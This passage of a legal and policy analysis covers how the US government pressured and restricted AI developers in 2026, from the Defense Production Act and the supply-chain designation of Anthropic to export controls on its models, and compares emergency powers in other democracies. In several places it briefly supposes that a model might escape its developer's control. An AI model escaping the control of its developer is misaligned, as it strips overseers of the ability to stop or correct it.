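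Commerce's regulations also help Anthropic. They allow allocation only when supply is too short for rated orders to meet defence needs, or when rated orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms; Claude was not in short supply. Commerce could rewrite the regulations, but until it did, a court might well hold the government to them. Bullock doesn't think either side's argument is a "slam dunk", which seems right.

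Forcing Anthropic to train the restrictions out of Claude would be much harder to defend, because the result looks like a new product. The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining is a kind of development. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the Act can require companies to accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make.

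Baker thinks the statute doesn't go that far, and that Congress should have written such a power clearly if it wanted one. The major questions doctrine supports this reading. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before claiming a power of great economic or political weight, and it featured in the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that the Defense Production Act's whole purpose is to direct the economy. That is a good argument for requiring priority access, but a much weaker one for making a company redesign its product.

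### The iPhone cases and free speech

The nearest precedents for compelled retraining come from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their existing powers. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused the request, concluding that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer".

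The San Bernardino case is a closer comparison than the Brooklyn case, where the phone ran an older operating system that Apple already knew how to get past. In San Bernardino, the FBI wanted Apple to write new software that would disable security features on a dead attacker's phone. A magistrate judge initially ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no court finally decided whether the government could make a company write software that weakened its own product. The government would also have a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps left by other laws.

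Apple had argued that making it write code would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Anthropic could similarly argue that deciding what to train Claude to refuse resembles an editorial judgement, and that an order to reverse that decision would make the company build something that expresses values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what to show on a website are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends to decisions made by algorithms.

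The government would reply that it was ordering a tool that does what the customer tells it, and that nobody would mistake a military system's output for Anthropic's opinion. This argument is stronger for a model that sorts satellite images than for one that discusses ethics with its users. The question is unsettled, and a court wouldn't need to answer it if it decided that the statute didn't authorise retraining.

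Even a lawful order might not get the government what it wanted. Researchers who stayed could do the retraining badly, and officials would struggle to prove it was deliberate.

### Could the Act switch a model off?

Hegseth wanted more from Claude, but in an AI emergency the government might want to stop a model. Commerce's regulations allow a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert a facility from one use to another.

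The Act suits the diversion of computing power quite well. If a cyberattack disabled hospitals and the government lacked the computing power to repair their systems, it could direct a cloud company to turn over a data centre that was training a commercial model. There would be a real shortage of a facility that national defence required.

The Act is less suited to stopping a model because it is dangerous. The government could argue that protecting critical infrastructure is part of national defence, but the Act deals with supply, and a model's danger is not a supply problem. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for halting a training run if it said that it needed the chips than if it said that the model might escape. A government in a hurry would be tempted to say that it needed the chips even if its real concern was the model escaping.

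### How a threat works without an order

A company threatened with a Title I order has to weigh possible criminal penalties and an uncertain lawsuit against conceding a contract term. It may also depend on the government for other contracts and permits. Officials risk much less, since they can withdraw a threat before a judge reviews it.

A threat to use the Act also avoids most of the controls on using it. The company has no order to appeal, and Commerce has no reason to check the demand against its regulations. A company could still sue over the threat in some cases. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten government action to coerce private parties into suppressing speech, but Anthropic would first have to show that training a model, or restricting its use, is speech.

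Anthropic held out against the February ultimatum and the administration designated it a supply-chain risk instead, so the episode is not a clear success for this tactic. Rozenshtein notes that the two positions are hard to reconcile, since a Title I order assumes that the country needs Anthropic's technology, while the designation treats it as a hazard. Still, one company's refusal is little evidence of what a smaller developer would do, or of how many companies settle such matters before the public hears of them.

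### Missiles, coal and a pipeline

The administration used other parts of the Act freely during 2026. On 11 June, after the war with Iran had depleted American munitions, Trump sent Hegseth a memorandum about weapons production and supply chains. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Title VII requires this finding before the government can arrange voluntary agreements between companies.

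Most of the activity was in energy. In April, Trump issued a series of Title III determinations, including one that natural gas capacity was critical to defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the funding that followed: up to $425 million for thirteen coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and, in October, $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The same month, Vice President JD Vance announced help for an oil refinery in Texas while campaigning there for a Republican Senate candidate. The money came from a $1 billion fund that Congress had created in 2025 with almost no instructions.

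These actions show that the "national defense" requirement now does little to limit the Act's use. If a pipeline can qualify partly because American allies need gas, an administration could easily say the same of a frontier model. But none of these actions forced a company to do anything, so they aren't evidence that the government would win a Title I case against an AI developer.

### The proposed limits

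On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, members of both parties introduced H.R. 7688 in the House. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and add a condition to Title I. The president could use the powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could narrow Title I as a whole. In the bill as introduced, however, the condition is in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. If it applies only to that subsection, the government could still send an AI developer a rated order without any emergency. Even if it applies to all of Title I, a president could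 look among the many emergencies already in force for one that fits.

Other changes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would affect AI developers more directly:

- An order would have to be "necessary" to promote national defence, where the present law also accepts "appropriate".
- The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise to $100,000.
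- Companies could challenge government action only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so a developer in San Francisco couldn't go to its local district court.
- The government could not use Title III to acquire 15 per cent or more of a company's shares.
- Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I.

The last of these could work against the bill's other limits. The grounds for refusing a rated order are in a regulation, and an agency might try to waive them for AI.

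### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently been renewing it for months at a time. Those provisions expired on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress restored them until 30 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025), and it later extended them to 30 September 2026.

The Act's current extension comes from H.R. 6500, a temporary funding law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026. One sentence of the law changes the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), so the Act was in force when the administration used it for energy projects in October. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, but those votes were on funding the whole government.

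If the Act lapsed on 11 December, the government could no longer issue new rated orders or allocations, or provide new Title III funding. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies that comply would survive, because the sunset clause exempts them. Contracts already made under the Act would continue, so a developer that had accepted a rated order in November would still be bound by it.

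Congress will probably not let the Act lapse for long, if at all. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expect another temporary funding law and that the White House has suggested one running to 31 March 2027. That law could easily extend the Act again, leaving its powers over AI developers unchanged.

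## How did the US government restrict AI models in 2026?

In 2026 the US government blacklisted one frontier developer, issued an order that led the same developer to withdraw two models, and asked another developer to limit a release. It also set up voluntary checks and kept their terms secret. It did all this without declaring an emergency over AI.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

When Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government work. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February, and he chose the designation.

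According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump posted on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have included work unrelated to the military.

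Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, before the legal paperwork was done. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, neither of which requires an emergency. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

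Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

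Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their remaining argument was that they could not trust the company. The government's behaviour also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

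Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 Act, was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal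 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The appeals court judges disagreed about whether a supplier's motive matters. Katsas held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about deliberate and deceptive subversion. She argued that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, warns that the majority's reading could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

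The two courts disagreed partly because they were interpreting different statutes. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. But the different wording can't explain why the courts also disagreed about whether the same conduct violated the Constitution.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on a back door. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could build its restrictions into the next one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty would justify testing each new model carefully, which the Pentagon already does, or switching to another supplier, but it is hard to see how it would justify stopping an aircraft-parts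 manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems, but it did not overturn Lin's decision against the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

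### The June executive order

The designation concerned what the government and its contractors could use. On 2 June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which addressed how developers release models.

Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattack and cyberdefence to be "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Participating developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners.

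Many people took this to mean a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not say when the public gets the model, or what makes a partner trusted. The government and a developer could agree to limit a model to a small group indefinitely. Just Security argues that this would suit the largest developers, which could help write the rules and then be protected by them. It notes that one law firm was already advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status. It also acknowledges that the order may have no effect.

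The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on the risk that the scheme would be too weak. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problems. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also create a target for hackers.

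Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Trump could hardly have imposed one this way, since he cited no specific statute. A developer couldn't enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no legal rights. The disclaimer also doesn't stop agencies from using powers they already have, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of its existing powers ten days after the order.

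### The letter of 12 June

Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The department cited national security. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) links the letter to concerns about the models' security capabilities.

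The letter did not require a general shutdown. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, and that the restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees.

To keep its American customers online, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone using the models. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment card, and perhaps a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. Business customers make this harder because one account may serve thousands of employees or pass the model's answers to the public through another company's app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

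The penalties also discouraged Anthropic from guessing which users were foreign. A wilful violation of US export-control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison, far more than under the Defense Production Act. The government can impose civil fines even for innocent mistakes. Anthropic had so many users that a system that identified foreigners correctly 99 per cent of the time would still have led to many violations a day.

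Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after the government lifted the restriction.

### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

The Commerce Department treated the restriction as an export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department general authority to impose these controls, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for the transactions the letter describes, even if the product isn't on any published control list. The department used such a letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published general rules.

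The restriction could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer studies controlled chip designs in a California office, the employer is considered to have exported the designs to India. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign under this rule.

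This rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees fairly well, since some of them presumably work with source code and unpublished training methods. It fits customers much less well, because they only type questions and receive answers while the weights and code stay in the data centre. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that selling computing power over the internet does not in itself count as exporting software or technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend export controls to remote access through the cloud, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

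The government could reply that an answer can itself contain controlled technology. If a model will write working attack software or explain a weapons process on request, giving a foreigner access to it is not very different from handing over documents with the same information. This is a good argument for blocking certain kinds of answers, but a weaker one for blocking all answers, since most requests have nothing to do with weapons.

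The restriction may also be broader than the regulations allow. They permit "is informed" letters on particular grounds, mostly concerning weapons or foreign military and intelligence services, and many of those grounds apply only to listed countries. A restriction on every foreign national applies equally to a hospital in Canada and a Chinese army laboratory. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, discusses the controls as unprecedented.

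A developer publishing model weights could also challenge restrictions on free-speech grounds, though a company selling access to a closed model would find this harder. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code online was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question stayed open.

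Anthropic would also have had trouble getting a court to consider these questions. Several of the grounds on which it won in San Francisco came from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution, or show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. In any case, three weeks is too short to settle such questions.

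### Requests, a secret framework and an accord

The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. A request needs no legal authority, and OpenAI was free to refuse. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products, so it may not have felt able to.

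OpenAI may also have cooperated willingly, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted out of fear. On the day of the June executive order, the company published its own policy paper on frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, but the administration has not published it. Conner notes that outsiders therefore don't know, among other things, which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's government, for example, has an institute that tests models before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still declining to give details.

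The government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn what officials were worried about. These reasons don't explain why it would also hide the procedure, such as how long a review can last, who makes the decision and how a developer can object.

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies publicly signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for putting the accord into practice. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside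 auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

### A fast response or a licensing system?

The administration's defenders can point to a real danger, because the best models had become good at cyberattacks and attackers anywhere can use a model sold online. Congress had passed no law to deal with this. Suspending access is also fairly mild, because the government can reverse it, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. If officials had good reason to think in June that foreign attackers could misuse these two models, waiting for a new law would have been irresponsible.

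But the letter was badly matched to that danger. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the models but stopped a British bank from using them to find holes in its own systems. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the threat justified cutting off everyone abroad. It also isn't clear that officials expected Americans to lose access too.

Critics think the government has created a licensing system without a statute. Conner's title calls it "de facto" licensing. In a formal system, a developer can't release a model until an official approves it, and the law sets out what the official must consider. In 2026 developers could legally release a model without asking, but they knew the government might shut it down afterwards. A cautious company would therefore ask first, and would bear most of the burdens of a licence without protections such as published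 criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

Unease about executive power over AI companies crosses party lines. In the supply-chain case, the groups that filed briefs for Anthropic included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Their briefs concerned the blacklisting, not the June letter, so these groups may not all consider the later events licensing. Some critics want the government to have a role in regulating AI. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the June letter as evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

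The models were available again within three weeks. Anthropic went on to release more capable ones, and the administration moved towards audits and negotiated commitments. Anyone who feared in June that government control would be permanent therefore has some reason to worry less. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the government chose to lift the restriction and no law required it to do so by any date. A less accommodating administration, or the same one after a serious attack, could have left it in place.

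"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July, when one developer had lost two models and another was limiting a release at officials' request. Whether the term fits the months since is less certain, because the document that would settle the question is secret.

### Control without a declaration

Trump would have needed a declared emergency to use IEEPA against Anthropic's models, and he would have had to report to Congress and renew the emergency every year. Anthropic could also have invoked the exemption for informational materials. The government avoided all of these modest checks by using export controls.

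The export-control system was an emergency measure for many years. When the previous export law lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the regulations in force, and presidents renewed it annually until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Congress was right to give the regulations a permanent basis, but a president no longer has to declare or renew an emergency to use these powers against an AI developer.

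Hegseth's letter made the supply-chain designation effective immediately and permanently, and gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. Congress received notice of the designation, as the law requires, but did not have to approve it.

Requests are even harder to check than orders, which a court can review and Congress can at least ask to see. If an official phones a developer and the developer delays a model, there may be no document, and the only people who know may both prefer to keep it quiet.

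Informal control, unlike an emergency order, depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic showed in February that a company can refuse and survive, at least while its commercial business is growing. In a crisis, the developer that the government most needed to stop might refuse its request. The government would then need a legal power that clearly applied, and the export-control law it used in June would do little to stop an American company from running a dangerous model for its own use.

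## What do other countries' emergency laws allow?

An American president can declare an emergency without anyone's agreement. Most other democracies involve a legislature, a court or regional governments early on, but several authorise the government to take private property more openly than US law does. These laws matter for AI even in countries without a leading developer such as Mistral in Paris or Google DeepMind in London. Large data centres are far more widespread than laboratories, and almost any government can try to block a foreign company's service.

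### How common emergency clauses are

About nine in ten national constitutions have explicit emergency provisions. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) coded 31 features of 351 past and present constitutions and found that they fell into six fairly distinct groups, although legal scholars often treat each country's emergency provisions as unique. The paper also built an Index of Emergency Powers, which combines six central elements of these provisions to measure how much power a government gains. Even within Europe, some constitutions regulate emergencies at length while others barely mention them, according to Horváth's comparison of forty constitutions in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*.

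An index of constitutions is limited because governments often rely on ordinary statutes instead. Canada's and Britain's emergency powers are in statutes. South Africa's constitution has one of the strictest emergency clauses in the world, but its government responded to the pandemic without using it. Asking the same five questions about each law is more useful: who declares the emergency, who must approve it, how long it lasts, what the government may never suspend, and who can end it.

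### France

Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require in a crisis. He can use it only when there is a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the normal working of the constitutional authorities has broken down. He must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, but none of them can stop him. The article sets no time limit and lists no protected rights, though parliament continues to sit and the president can't dissolve the National Assembly.

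Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used the emergency powers in Article 16 of the French constitution. He invoked it in April 1961, after four retired generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months. Since a 2008 amendment, sixty members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council after thirty days whether the conditions for using the powers still hold. After sixty days, the Council must examine this without being asked. It only gives a public opinion, which the article doesn't require the president to follow.

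French governments use a 1955 statute on states of emergency to respond to terrorism and riots. The cabinet can declare an emergency for twelve days, and only parliament can extend it. During an emergency, the police can search homes and confine people to a particular address without a judge's prior approval. The emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted nearly two years because parliament extended it six times.

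### Germany and South Africa

Germany wrote its 1968 emergency amendments to avoid repeating the Weimar Republic, whose president could rule by decree. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, declares a "state of defence", not the chancellor, and it must find that an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent. This takes two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a joint committee of the two chambers decides. If an attack has already begun and nobody is able to vote, the state of defence begins automatically.

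In Germany, a state of defence has no expiry date, but the Bundestag and Bundesrat can end it at any time. The Constitutional Court must be able to keep working, and even a constitutional amendment can't remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. A lesser "state of tension" makes standby powers over the economy available and also requires a two-thirds vote. Germany has never declared either.

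Section 37 of South Africa's constitution is a reaction to the apartheid governments that renewed a national emergency every year in the late 1980s. The president can declare an emergency for 21 days, and the National Assembly can extend it by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs the votes of more than half of all members, and each later one needs 60 per cent. Any competent court can rule on the declaration, the extensions and the measures taken. The government may never suspend certain rights, including human dignity, life and freedom from torture.

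Section 37 also forbids laws that excuse officials for illegal acts during an emergency. That rules out Gross's idea of letting the legislature forgive them afterwards.

No South African government has used section 37. During the pandemic, ministers relied on the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The law lets a minister declare a "state of disaster" for up to three months and then extend it a month at a time, with no vote in the Assembly. The pandemic state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022, and during it the government restricted movement and at times banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco. Under section 37, the government would have needed the votes of 60 per cent of the Assembly to extend it beyond about four months.

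The disaster law doesn't let the government suspend rights, so courts could test its rules against the full Bill of Rights. But a strict emergency clause evidently does little to limit how long government control lasts if the government can use an easier law instead.

### The United Kingdom

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) lets British ministers make emergency regulations without a separate declaration. An emergency includes war, terrorism and any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting energy supplies, communications or health services. A major cyberattack would easily qualify. The minister must be satisfied that the regulations are urgently needed, that existing law is inadequate, and that each measure is proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

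The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including changing other Acts. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act, or create offences punishable by more than three months in prison. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down.

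No government has ever used these powers, even during the pandemic, probably because a British government with a majority can simply pass a new law. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday to stop the closure of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. By that evening, ministers had a law that let them tell a steel company how to use its plant and take control of the plant if the company refused. In an AI crisis, the 2004 Act would matter mostly in the first day or two, or if Parliament could not meet.

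### Canada, and the emergency of 2022

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, which earlier governments had abused. It divides emergencies into four types, each with its own powers and time limit:

- a public welfare emergency, caused by a natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution (90 days)
- a public order emergency, caused by threats to national security (30 days)
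- an international emergency, caused by coercion or serious violence involving other countries (60 days)
- a war emergency (120 days)

The cabinet makes the declaration and can renew it for the same period. It must first have reasonable grounds to believe that the situation is a national emergency, which means, among other things, that no other Canadian law can deal with it effectively. The cabinet must also consult the provinces.

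Canada's Parliament has an unusually strong role in emergencies. The government must put an emergency declaration to both Houses within seven sitting days, and if either votes against it, the emergency ends that day. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force another vote later. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms continues to apply throughout. Within sixty days of the end of an emergency, the government must set up an inquiry into why it declared the emergency and what it did.

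The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, after protesters against pandemic rules filled central Ottawa with trucks and blocked several border crossings. It declared a public order emergency, banned some gatherings and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week later, and the government withdrew it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

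The inquiry reported in 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold for the declaration, but the Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that it had not. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026 in *2026 FCA 6*, finding that the government had exceeded its legal authority and infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

The declaration's main problem was the requirement that no other law would work. On the morning of the declaration, the head of the national police wrote that officers had not yet used all their existing powers. Police had already dealt with most of the protests outside Ottawa under ordinary law. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, Ottawa was short of police officers, not legal powers. Most of the provinces had also told the cabinet that the declaration was unnecessary. The court accepted that a cabinet can't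 check every statute before it acts, or wait indefinitely for the provinces. But it held that suspending the normal division of powers between the provinces and the federal government "requires more than convenience".

The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case. The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that government lawyers accuse the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". This seems unfair on the main point, since the police chief wrote the message before the declaration. Under the timetable in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), written arguments will continue until May 2027, more than five years after the nine-day emergency, and the court has not set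 a hearing date.

One part of the ruling could matter in a digital crisis. To declare a public order emergency, the government had to show a threat to national security, and it relied on the part of the definition that covers "serious violence" against people or property. The government argued that making critical infrastructure unusable was as dangerous as physically damaging it. The court replied that this reading could "stifle all kinds of protests", as quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a blog post whose author had helped lawyers for one of the challengers.

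The court was thinking of blocked pipelines and railways, but its reasoning could cover an AI-driven attack that locked a hospital's computers without breaking them. The government could also rely on the parts of the definition that cover sabotage and secret foreign interference. If a model had escaped its developer's control by mistake, the cabinet could perhaps call this an "accident" and declare a public welfare emergency.

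### Taking over a data centre

Governments wrote all these laws without frontier AI in mind, so we can only infer from their wording how they would apply to an AI company.

France has the broadest requisition power of the democracies compared here, and it doesn't depend on a declared emergency. Under a military planning law passed in 2023, the cabinet can requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter an actual or foreseeable threat to the population or to activities essential to the nation. The power would easily cover a data centre, and probably the engineers who run it. Because the law covers services, the government could order Mistral to run a model for it without taking the weights. The state would owe compensation. The same law lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, much like a rated order in the United States.

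British emergency regulations can allow property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed, "with or without compensation". Ministers could use them to take over a data centre or have a model's weights deleted. Ministers would probably have to pay for anything they kept, because the regulations must respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property.

In Canada, the government's powers depend on the type of emergency. It can requisition property in a public welfare emergency and control an entire industry, including its equipment, in an international emergency. In a public order emergency, it can prohibit the use of specified property, which might be enough to shut down a data centre.

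The Canadian government has to pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss because of its emergency measures. A developer could therefore claim even if the government had only ordered it to stop running a model, whereas in the United States it might well get nothing. In return for compensation, a Canadian company would have to give up its right to sue, and the cabinet can cap the payments.

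Two other provisions of the Canadian Act would be useful in an AI emergency. The first bars the government from using its international emergency powers to censor or control the communication of information "regardless of its form or characteristics". A developer that wanted to publish model weights would surely cite this, and the argument would resemble the American one over informational materials. The second requires the government to show any order it doesn't publish to a committee of both Houses, which meets in private and has thirty days to revoke or amend the order.

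Germany would have more trouble using its emergency powers. Its standby laws would let the government direct industry and requisition property, but most of them can be used only in a state of defence or tension. A cyberattack by a foreign state might count as an armed attack if it killed people. It would be hard to describe a model's escape from a German data centre as an armed attack, and officials would probably rely on ordinary police powers against immediate dangers. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution is more flexible, since it covers any "public emergency" that threatens the life of the nation, and property is among the rights that the government may suspend.

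### Blocking a service

In May 2024, France declared a state of emergency over riots in New Caledonia, its territory in the Pacific, and blocked TikTok there for two weeks. France's 1955 emergency statute allows ministers to block online services that incite or glorify terrorism. That power did not really fit the situation, so the government also relied on an older doctrine that courts had developed for exceptional circumstances.

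In April 2025, France's highest administrative court ruled that the government's block on TikTok was unlawful because it had no time limit. The court said the government could cut off an entire service in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as it took to find a less drastic measure. Under this ruling, France could probably cut off a dangerous AI model for a few days while the developer added safeguards, but not block it indefinitely.

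### The European Union

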